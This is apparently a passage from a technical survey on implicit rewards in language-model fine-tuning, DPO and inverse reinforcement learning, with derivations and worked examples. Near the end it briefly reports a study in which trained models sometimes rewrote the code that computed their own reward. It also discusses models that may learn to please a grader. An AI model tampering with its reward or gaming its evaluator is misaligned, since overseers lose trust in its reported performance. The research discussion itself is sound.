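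Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, give a longer derivation of the fine-tuning loss. They start by minimising an f-divergence between the model's behaviour and the demonstrators', plus a KL penalty towards the base model. They then rewrite this problem as a search over rewards and substitute the implicit reward. When the divergence is total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the result is the usual fine-tuning loss. They conclude that fine-tuning learns an implicit reward, as DPO does.

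In their derivation, Wang, Cheng and colleagues take the convex conjugate of total variation, a function derived from the divergence, to be f\*(t) = t. This holds only for t between −1/2 and 1/2, but log-ratios can be much larger. Using it for every t replaces total variation with a requirement to match the demonstrators exactly. A KL penalty can't affect the solution under that requirement, which is why they find that it contributes nothing to the gradient.

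*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate reward network instead, alternating between training the policy on the current reward and training the network to score demonstrations above the policy's own responses. Its guarantee for a finite dataset assumes bounded rewards and a lower bound on the reference model's log-probabilities. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 summaries written by a model nearly seven times as large. Its win rate against the larger model rose from 24% after fine-tuning to 33%. Exact optimisation would have given no such gain, so the gain must come from the restricted reward network, training on the model's own outputs, or incomplete fine-tuning.

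In a second experiment, on dialogue data, the reward network's average accuracy on a public benchmark of preference pairs rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on safety pairs fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the level of guessing. High-quality conversations don't necessarily show what the demonstrators would consider unsafe.

#### Pretraining as the first reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to pretraining as well. They assume that the training text comes from an expert who maximises an unknown reward plus entropy. This is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, so no earlier model is needed. They pad all responses to the same length and treat the network's logits as Q-values, which estimate the total future reward of each possible next token. The value of a partial text s is

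V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

where α is the weight on entropy. If token a extends s to s′, its reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving α log π(y|x) + V(x). The reward of a response is therefore its log-probability scaled by α, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward from pretraining is then the first term in the sum of rewards across stages.

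This reward is high for common text, whether or not the text is true or useful. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on it could amplify a model's biases. The single-stage formula shows how this can happen when a stage rewards π_0's own log-probabilities and penalises distance from π_0, because the optimum is then π_0 raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. In the three-response example with β = 1, this raises the probability of B, the harmful response, from 60% to 82%. Sharpening the distribution in this way can also help when the most likely answers tend to be correct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own reward raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%.

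The guarantee that such a reward predicts the expert's preferences is weak for long responses. The error in a predicted choice between two responses is at most αHε/2, where H is the length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens, which makes it uninformative because the error can never exceed 1.

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy doesn't determine the reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) gets a unique answer by choosing the reward with the smallest norm, which is a convention rather than evidence about the expert. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats inverse reinforcement learning more generally, and its recovery method assumes, among other things, an explicit anchor that fixes part of the reward in advance.

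#### A reward for each token

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite inverse soft Q-learning as maximum likelihood with an additional regularisation term. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case of this method, assuming no discounting of later tokens and no additional regularisation of the reward. They also prove that a small error in the policy implies a small error in the reward, but this theorem requires a strongly convex regulariser, which the first proof assumes is absent.

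In their experiments, Li, Vu and colleagues rewarded each token with its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning with this reward, GPT-4o preferred the new models to the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, across four base models and three benchmarks. With log-probability alone as the reward, the range fell to 40% to 51%. That reward favours short responses, because every additional token lowers a response's log-probability.

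The more successful reward is the implicit reward of the second half of fine-tuning. At the exact optimum, a KL-penalised stage with this reward would repeat the change from that half with a weight of 1/β. The improvement therefore suggests that moving further in the same direction was useful, but it does not show that the demonstrators were maximising the log-ratio.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes both pretraining and fine-tuning as behaviour cloning (direct imitation) and treats learning a reward model as a separate step. The behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning views can lead to the same trained model, but the latter adds the claim that demonstrators choose responses in proportion to the exponential of a reward, relative to π_0 or a uniform distribution. A dataset that mixes many writers with different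 aims also has a distribution q, but log(q/π_0) needn't be any writer's reward.

### Short training as an unstated constraint

Developers usually fine-tune for a few passes at a small learning rate, which keeps the model near its starting point without an explicit penalty. In an idealised case, this correspondence is exact. Suppose the model can adjust the logit of every response separately. One step of gradient descent with learning rate ε adds ε(q − π_0) to the logits, so the new policy is

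π_1(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(ε [q(y|x) − π_0(y|x)])/Z(x)

This is the optimum of a KL-penalised stage with β = 1/ε, so a smaller learning rate means a stronger penalty. But the reward is q − π_0 instead of log(q/π_0). In the first row of the earlier table, A, B and C would have rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 instead of 1.25, −1.79 and 0.

The two rewards differ most for rare responses. If the starting model gives a response with probability 0.001 and the demonstrators never give it, its reward for one step is only −0.001. Training to the optimum would remove the response, which corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. Stopping early can therefore preserve such responses.

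Each later step uses the difference between q and the current model, so the total reward depends on the whole course of training. Real networks also share parameters between responses, and common optimisers rescale the gradient. So although we can expect a short run with small updates to keep the model near its starting point, that doesn't justify assigning the run a particular β or treating its log-ratios as the demonstrators' reward.

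Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a smaller learning rate during fine-tuning helps the next stage. They reduced it from the common value of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the length-adjusted win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. But when another preference method, SimPO, followed fine-tuning, Mistral's win rate on the Arena-Hard test fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. The comparison models were public checkpoints rather than new runs, so other differences in training may have contributed.

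They also tried fine-tuning losses that directly discourage large log-ratios. One, based on the Pearson chi-squared divergence, reduces the benefit of making a demonstration more likely as its log-ratio grows, and eventually reverses it. The results suggest that the best fine-tuned model isn't necessarily the best starting point for preference tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained with this loss scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuned ones before DPO but higher after it, at 20.1% against 19.4% for Llama and 23.1% against 21.5% for Mistral.

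**Another option is to keep the fine-tuning loss during alignment.** *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) minimises that loss while requiring each average reward to reach a chosen minimum. It uses no separate KL penalty, so it doesn't need a reference model in memory. The fine-tuning loss itself acts as a forward KL penalty that keeps the model close to the demonstrators, so the rewards don't simply add in the log-probabilities.

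### What later stages can restore

Fine-tuning rarely makes a response impossible, but it can make one so unlikely that restoring it becomes impractical. The table shows what it would take to raise one response to a probability of 50% if all the others had the same reward as each other.

| Probability after fine-tuning | KL divergence needed (nats) | Reward advantage needed at β = 0.1 | Average samples until it appears |
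|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 5 |
| one in a thousand | 2.8 | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| one in a million | 6.2 | 1.38 | 1 million |
| one in a trillion | 13.1 | 2.76 | 1 trillion |

The KL divergence and the required reward grow with the logarithm of the response's rarity, but the number of samples needed to find the response grows in proportion to its rarity. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples. With eight samples per prompt, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a one-in-a-million response would appear in about one group in 125,000. Removing the KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's training, reduces the reward needed to move towards that response but doesn't help the model sample it in the first place.

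Small changes to the probabilities of individual tokens can make a response this unlikely. If fine-tuning halves the probability of each token in a 20-token response, the whole response becomes about a million times less likely. Further supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning can still raise its probability directly if the response is in the training data.

This persistence can help or hinder a developer. If the demonstrations contain no harmful answers, the model may never produce one for a later helpfulness stage to reinforce. But if they contain only refusals, it may never produce a helpful and safe answer to reinforce either.

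## What the ratio between two models reveals about reward

Anyone with a trained model and its reference model can compute the log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to a response. If the training stage between them reached its optimum, this log-ratio equals r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), so recovering the reward also requires the unknown values β and log Z(x). Several rewards may fit the same data, however much of it there is. Under the criterion that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, this ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all of those rewards would lead to the same result.

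### Offset, scale and stage

**The offset log Z(x) differs between prompts.** In the three-response example, A has a reward of log 4 after the helpfulness stage and a log-ratio of 0.16. On the second prompt from the earlier example, where the reference model gave a good and a poor answer equal probability, the good answer also has a reward of log 4, but its log-ratio is 0.47. Rewarded answers already made up 80% of responses to the first prompt, so training could not raise their probability as much. If the responses to a prompt are all equally good or all equally bad, every log-ratio is zero.

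A log-ratio of zero isn't a neutral point either, so a negative implicit reward doesn't show that the judges disliked a response. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once the model has changed at all. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this identity to explain why chosen responses often become less probable during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses resemble the reference model's own, so their average log-ratio has to fall. When the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell after such fine-tuning, while the gap between them widened. Without the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

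The two models determine only r/β, so the scale of the reward is missing. Preference data can supply it, since the Bradley-Terry model links the size of a reward difference to how often judges disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind determine more about the reward than perfectly consistent ones, which determine at most the order of the responses.

**Comparing only the first and last models doesn't reveal how the reward was split between stages.** In the example, these two models are consistent with a helpfulness stage followed by a safety stage, but equally consistent with a single stage with rewards of log 4, −log 3 and 0. They would also fit a longer pipeline with one extra stage that strongly rewarded refusals and another that exactly reversed it. Even a full set of checkpoints can't separate aims that developers combined within one stage, such as r +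 λg.

Public releases often omit the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses log-ratios to score the steps of AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act over many turns. For Olmo 3, that checkpoint was available, so the paper compares the final Instruct model with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the paper uses the base model instead, so the ratio covers all of post-training.

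How much these gaps matter depends on the use.

| Use of the log-ratio | Needs the offset? | Needs β? | Needs the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank responses to one prompt by the combined reward | no | no | no |
| Rank responses to different prompts | yes | no, if β is the same for both | no |
| Predict how often one stage's judges prefer one response to another | no | yes | yes |
| Make the same change to the odds in another model | no | no | no |

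### The increment and the total

The log-ratio measures how a stage changed the model. The finished model's behaviour also depends on the probabilities it started with. In the example, the two add up as follows.

| Response | Pretrained log-probability | Increment from both stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful and safe | −1.61 | 1.20 | −0.41 |
| B, helpful and harmful | −0.51 | −1.28 | −1.79 |
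| C, refusal | −1.61 | −0.18 | −1.79 |

The increment is log 3 higher for C than for B, so training favoured refusing over giving the harmful answer. But the original model gave B three times as often as C, so the totals are equal and the finished model produces the two equally often. An auditor who looked only at the increment would overestimate how strongly the finished model favours refusal, and would miss from the total alone that training had favoured it.

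Both quantities count as rewards for the same policy, under different penalties. Expanding the KL term turns the single-stage objective into

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] + β H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. The policy that is best for r under a KL penalty is therefore also best for r + β log π_ref under an entropy bonus. Dividing this second reward by β gives the total, up to a constant for the prompt.

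The difference matters when a program searches for the most probable response instead of sampling one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that, for an optimal policy, this is a search for the response with the highest total. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses and extends each of them. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred their DPO models' summaries to the reference summaries 10–15% more often than with one. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and GPT-4 preferred them less often. The researchers interpret this decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward, though the total they maximised also included the reference model's log-probabilities.

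Like any log-probability, the total also favours short responses and common strings, regardless of quality. Dividing by the reference probability removes much of this effect. In an airline customer-service transcript that Oh and colleagues examined, correct tool calls had low log-probabilities but positive log-ratios.

### What the ratio measures for a single token

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Each token's log-ratio also reflects how that token affects what can follow it, so it can't be read as the reward for that token alone.

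Let s be the prompt together with the tokens so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding a. Suppose each token has a reward r(s,a), which may be zero for all but the last. Two functions summarise the future:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

V is zero once the response has ended. V(s) is called the soft value of s, and it is the highest average future reward, minus β times the future KL divergence, that any policy can get from there. At the prompt itself, it equals β log Z(x). Choosing the next token is then another single-stage problem, with Q(s,a) in place of the reward of a response. The best policy is

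π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

and taking logarithms gives

**β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s)**

The right-hand side is an advantage, which measures how much better a token is than the value of the text before it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, advantages average zero over the policy's own actions. Here they average β times the KL divergence at that point, because V(s) subtracts the penalty. Tokens sampled from the trained model therefore have positive log-ratios on average, and their sum tends to grow with response length.

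Suppose A and B in the example both begin with "Sure" and continue with either safe or harmful details, and C is just "Sorry". If β = 1 and the combined reward is given on the last token, the two stages change the token probabilities as follows.

| Token | Original probability | Final probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| safe details, after "Sure" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
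| harmful details, after "Sure" | 0.75 | 0.20 | −1.32 |

"Sure" receives no reward, but its log-ratio is slightly positive because the value rises from 0.18 at the prompt to 0.22 after it. After the helpfulness stage alone, "Sure" has a log-ratio of 0.16 and both kinds of details have a log-ratio of zero, even though only the details are rewarded. Their log-ratios are zero because, once the response has begun with "Sure", either continuation receives the same reward, log 4.

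Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this pattern in a model trained with DPO. The writer of one forum post in their data had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary of the post to say $250,000 for a management position, and the log-ratios singled out the tokens with those errors. The model had learned which parts made a summary worse, although its training data compared only whole summaries. The researchers present three such examples as qualitative evidence and don't measure how often the method finds the error.

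### Adding up over a response

Rearranging the token formula gives the reward of each token:

r(s,a) = β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s′)

When we add this up over a response, the value after each token cancels against the value before the next. Only the first value remains:

**Σ r(s,a) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + V(x)**

Since V(x) is β log Z(x), this is the same as the formula for whole responses. For A, the sum is 0.04 + 1.16 + 0.18, which equals log 4 (about 1.39) up to rounding.

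The same cancellation prevents anyone from working out how the reward was divided among the tokens. If Φ is any function of the text so far that is zero at the prompt and at the end of a response, then adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward, where s and s′ are the text before and after that token, doesn't change the total for any complete response. The best policy and the judges' choices between complete responses also stay the same. In the helpfulness stage, setting Φ to log 4 after "Sure" moves the whole reward from the details to the word "Sure".

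This is called potential-based shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that it preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from rescaling by a positive factor, no other kind of change does so without further assumptions about the environment. For language models, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that shaping also leaves preferences between complete responses unchanged. Of all the rewards related by shaping, the log-ratio times β is the one whose soft value is zero everywhere. It gives each token credit for its entire effect on the future.

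Counting unknowns shows how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent with n states and k actions. Its reward function has n × k values, but its policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent values, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves one free number per state. They prove that if the policy gives every action some probability, any choice of these n numbers as the state values is consistent with exactly one reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the result and examines what several experts would add. For a language model, every unfinished response is a state, so there is a very large number of free numbers.

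Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use token log-ratios to choose training data. They train a small model with DPO, score every token in a larger dataset, and train another model on only the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in chosen responses and the lowest in rejected ones. Their derivation assumes that a response's reward can be split into rewards for its tokens. This is always possible, since the whole reward can go on the last token, but there are many possible splits and the comparisons give no reason to prefer one. Good results from this method would show that the log-ratios identify useful tokens to train on, but not that the judges had valued those tokens in themselves.

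### When the ambiguity matters

Shaping doesn't matter for reproducing the trained policy, but it does matter for predicting what the same reward would produce under new conditions. The two models from the first run are consistent with a reward for the word "Sure" or a reward for the help that follows it. Suppose developers add a filter that replaces everything after "Sure" with an error message, and then repeat the helpfulness stage. If the reward was for the word, the best policy would still begin with "Sure" 94% of the time. If it was for the help, the share would fall back to the original 80%.

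The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't rule this out. It covers a bonus that depends on the text reached, and the filter changes which text "Sure" leads to, so a number permanently attached to the word is a different reward in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ, a reward that fits all the original behaviour can have any average value.

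A second environment can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that the optimal policies for one reward in two sufficiently different environments determine that reward up to a constant. But *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if one shaping function in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same altered reward. Ordinary text generation offers no second environment, because adding a token to a text always has the same result. An agent's tools could behave differently in two settings, but the developers would have to train a separate policy in each, rather than run one finished policy in both.

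Comparisons between fragments of behaviour would also help. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible step. For language models, judges would have to rate a word such as "Sure" by its immediate reward, ignoring anything that might follow, which is hardly a natural way to judge text.

### When tools and users reply unpredictably

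For an agent, the next state depends on what a tool returns or a user writes, as well as on the agent's own tokens. Q(s,a) then contains the average of V(s′) over the possible replies. In Remark 1 of their paper, Oh and colleagues derive the reward of a token in this case:

r(s,a) = β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − E[V(s′)]

The values no longer cancel, because the formula subtracts the average value of the next state while the following step starts from the value of the state that actually occurred. Oh and colleagues say that the leftover terms vanish when replies are predictable. Strictly, V(x) remains, as in the previous derivation, but it has no effect on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding and subtracting the value of each state that occurred gives

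total reward = V(x) + sum of the log-ratios × β + Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the replies were than expected. It averages to zero over many runs, but in a single run it can be larger than everything else.

Suppose an agent can either call a tool that works half the time or give up. A successful call earns a reward of 2, and a failed call or giving up earns 0. The reference model chooses each action half the time, and β = 1. A call earns 1 on average, so V(x) is 0.62 and the trained agent calls the tool 73% of the time.

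| Run | Total reward | V(x) | Log-ratio | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calls the tool, which works | 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |
| calls the tool, which fails | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −1 |
| gives up | 0 | 0.62 | −0.62 | 0 |

The log-ratio is the same for the successful call and the failed one. It is also higher for the failed call than for giving up, although both earned no reward. Exponentially reweighting whole transcripts would give a different result, in which the tool works in 88% of the calls, but training the agent can't make the tool more reliable.

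According to Proposition 1 of Oh and colleagues, β times the log-ratio equals the advantage Q(s,a) − V(s) for every state and token, whether or not the replies are predictable. The proof solves the single-stage problem separately in each state, using a Q that already averages over the replies. The result requires an exactly optimal policy and a reference model that gives every token a nonzero probability. In the example, the advantage of calling the tool is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38.

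Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage and use it to choose between agents' runs, predict failures and locate errors. They argue that it also applies to algorithms that clip updates instead of penalising KL divergence. They describe it as comparing an action with the average action, but this is not exact because, as noted above, V(s) is lower than the average of Q under the trained policy by the size of the KL penalty. An advantage leaves out how promising the situation was to begin with, so an agent that acts perfectly in a hopeless situation can have the same score as one that acts perfectly in an easy one. The score is therefore useful for judging decisions but is not guaranteed to predict success. Q also assumes that the trained policy takes all the later steps, so when one model scores another's transcript, the result describes how well the scoring model would be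 expected to do if it continued from there.

### Any change can be described as a reward

All these results start from the assumption that the trained model is optimal for some reward. That assumption is always true. Take any two models that give some probability to the same responses, and define

r(x,y) = β log[π_1(y|x)/π_0(y|x)]

If r is defined as β log(π_1/π_0), then π_0 exp(r/β) is π_1, Z(x) is 1, and π_1 is the best policy for r when π_0 is the reference. This holds even if the change from π_0 to π_1 is random, as noted for supervised fine-tuning. It also holds for models from two different developers, neither trained from the other, if they use the same vocabulary. Likewise, π_0 is the best policy for −r when π_1 is the reference. For single tokens, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues conclude that a language model's logits are always the optimal Q function for some reward, though that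 reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

For a prompt with three possible responses, the reward has two meaningful numbers once we ignore the offset, and the policy also has two. Some reward therefore fits any policy perfectly, so the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence of how a model was trained, and still less of its goals. Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to optimal for the reward used in training, but they call this assumption "barely falsifiable" because outsiders rarely know the training configuration.

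One way to make the claim testable is to require that the implicit reward match the reward the developers used. If a stage rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, exact optimality implies that the log-ratios for a prompt take only two values, 1/β apart. All correct answers to that prompt should therefore have the same log-ratio, regardless of length or style. A developer with the two checkpoints and the scoring program can check this on any prompt.

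Another test uses responses and judgements held out from training. If the implicit reward reflects what the judges valued, it should predict their choices between new responses. Adding random noise to the parameters would also define an implicit reward, but we would have no reason to expect it to predict anyone's choices better than chance.

As a third test, a developer can check how stages combine by running the same stage from two different starting models and comparing the log-ratios. In the example, safety training multiplies the odds of A against B by 12 whether it starts from the original model or from the helpful one. The definition of the log-ratio doesn't guarantee this agreement. It does guarantee that the log-ratios of consecutive models add up to the log-ratio between the first and the last, so checking that sum proves nothing.

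The same principle applies to inverse reinforcement learning in general. Cao and colleagues point out that a fitting reward may not exist if it has to stay the same over time or explain behaviour in two environments. When one does exist, it gives more information about the agent than a reward that could have fitted any behaviour.

### A description or a goal

If a model passes all of these tests, its implicit reward accurately describes what training reinforced, but this doesn't show that the model pursues that reward. An outsider calculates the log-ratio from two models, and the trained model doesn't have access to the reference model's probabilities while it writes a response. The implicit reward is just as well defined in DPO, where training never gives the model a reward for a response.

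In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner made the general case that we shouldn't expect trained agents to value reward for its own sake by default. In reinforcement learning, reward determines how the algorithm changes the network's parameters. These changes strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and those computations needn't include any representation of reward or desire for it. A model rewarded for helpful answers might have learned to answer questions in detail, or to work out what the grader wants and produce that. If both versions give the same probabilities on every prompt an investigator tries, their log-ratios on those prompts are identical.

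*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz et al., 2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to recover the objectives of language models trained to produce less toxic text. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences and could be used to train other models, though they weren't unique. These results conflict with Turner's argument only if one takes the recovered reward to be the model's own goal. A reward can summarise a model's behaviour well enough to predict it, and even to reproduce it in another model, without the first model ever computing that reward.

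Turner's argument is weaker where a system explicitly searches for high reward. The beam search of Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues is a modest example. A model that only samples tokens needn't be maximising anything, but once a search program selects its most probable responses, the combined system maximises the total reward. Too much search made the summaries worse. A planner that predicts the consequences of its actions and scores them with a learned reward would be a clearer case.

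Training can also produce behaviour directed at the reward process itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. In rare cases, the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, although no earlier task had trained them to do so. This result is compatible with Turner's claim about what happens by default.

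An investigator could distinguish the two versions of the helpful model only in situations where they behave differently. For example, the investigator could tell the model that the grader now prefers short answers and see whether it stops answering in detail. The log-ratios on those prompts would differ between the two versions, but interpreting the difference would still require a hypothesis about what the model was trying to do.

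## When the model or the preference data break the derivation

DPO recovers the reward behind a set of comparisons if the policy can take any form and the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real networks and judges rarely meet these conditions exactly, and many datasets record only one judgement for each pair of responses. Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO's statistical guarantees depend on suitable assumptions about the preference data.

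### DPO as a projection

If a network can't represent every distribution, its log-ratios with the reference model can't match every reward. A model with d parameters can produce at most a d-dimensional surface of implicit rewards, in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair. The true reward usually lies off this low-dimensional surface.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove which point on the surface DPO chooses. With unlimited data from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO minimises

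Σ n(x,y,y′) × KL( P\*(y preferred to y′) ‖ P_θ(y preferred to y′) )

where n is the number of times judges compared the two responses, P\* is the true probability of each choice, and P_θ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the surface, and the counts determine which errors matter most. If the true reward lies on the surface, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. If it lies off the surface, different counts can lead to different policies, even when every judgement is sound.

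### Learning to favour the second-best response

Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample has one prompt and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can make y₁ more likely than y₃ only by making y₂ less likely.

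Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are a, −a and 0, where a = βθ. Judges compare y₁ with y₃ ten times as often as either of the other pairs.

| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference in implicit reward | Value of a that would match | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂ | −1 | 2a | −0.5 | 5 |
| y₁ and y₃ | 1 | a | 1 | 50 |
| y₂ and y₃ | 2 | −a | −2 | 5 |

No value of a fits all three rows. To find the best compromise, set the derivative of the expected DPO loss to zero:

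5 × 2[σ(2a) − σ(−1)] + 50[σ(a) − σ(1)] − 5[σ(−a) − σ(2)] = 0

The solution is a ≈ 0.40. With β = 1, the policy's probabilities for y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response, y₂, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.90. The frequent comparisons correctly favour y₁ over y₃, but this model can fit them only by making y₂ less likely.

With ten comparisons of each pair, a is about −0.43. The probabilities are then about 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the average reward rises to 2.17. But equal counts can also lower the average reward. If the reference model has θ = 2, it already gives y₁ a probability of 0.87. Equal counts move θ to 1.57, and the average reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87, because most of the probability taken from y₁ goes to y₃.

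Giving the policy a second parameter would prevent these failures, because it could then set all three probabilities freely. More data or a better optimiser wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited judgements and an exact minimum.

### Two-stage training with the same limited model

Two-stage training uses an explicit reward model, as in RLHF. If that model is accurate, the best policy can't have a lower average reward than the reference model, because the reference model is also an available policy and has zero KL divergence from itself. In the counterexample with β = 1, the best θ is about −1.0, which gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 and an average reward of 2.42.

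When β is large, the policy stays near the reference model and Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximate solution:

θ\* = θ_0 + (1/β) F⁻¹ A r

Here θ_0 contains the reference model's parameters, A r measures how quickly the average reward changes with each parameter, and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the KL divergence grows. In the counterexample, A r is (r₁ − r₂)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3, so θ\* is −1/(2β).

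The reward of y₃ doesn't appear in this solution. Any two rewards with the same r₁ − r₂ lead to the same policy, so Gopalan and colleagues place them in the same equivalence class. The rewards in a class differ only by a constant for each prompt when the policy is unrestricted, but they can differ much more when it is limited.

This makes it harder to infer a reward from two models, even after perfect two-stage training. The approximate solution has implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for y₁, y₂ and y₃. An observer who knew only the two models would therefore rank y₃ above y₁, although the true reward ranks y₁ above y₃.

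DPO does worse here because it uses the limited policy as its reward model. If the explicit reward model were also limited to rewards of the form a, −a and 0, it would learn a = 0.40, and two-stage training would produce the same error as DPO. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves a connection of this kind between DPO and two-stage training for restricted classes of policies.

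#### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset during training. The offsets may change the reward only within its equivalence class, so they help fit the comparisons without changing the policy that two-stage training would produce. In the counterexample, offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 turn the implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 into 1, 2 and 0, which match every true difference, so the counts no longer have any effect. AuxDPO gives θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 2.20, the approximate solution for β = 1 rather than the exact one.

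The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two variants, IPO (identity preference optimisation), which uses a squared loss, and DPOP, which penalises drops in the probability of chosen responses. The model's accuracy before preference training was 25.4%.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
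|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

In a separate test of whether models gave the better answer a higher score, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data.

It is less clear that AuxDPO helps large models for the reason the theory gives. The offsets must satisfy one equation per model parameter, and Gopalan and colleagues note that a dataset usually has far fewer examples than the model has parameters. With 8 billion equations and far fewer unknowns, the only exact solution is almost certainly to set every offset to zero, which is ordinary DPO. The implementation enforces the equations only approximately, one batch at a time, and is designed to keep the offsets away from zero. But one result supports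 the theory, as AuxDPO also had a significant advantage when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where limited capacity should matter most.

### Does the best policy have to favour the chosen response?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that DPO can differ from reward-based training even if the policy can take any form. The argument has four steps:

1. The best policy's log-odds for the chosen response against the rejected one are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.
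2. If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the best policy still favours it.
3. DPO's derivation assumes that the best policy favours the chosen response.
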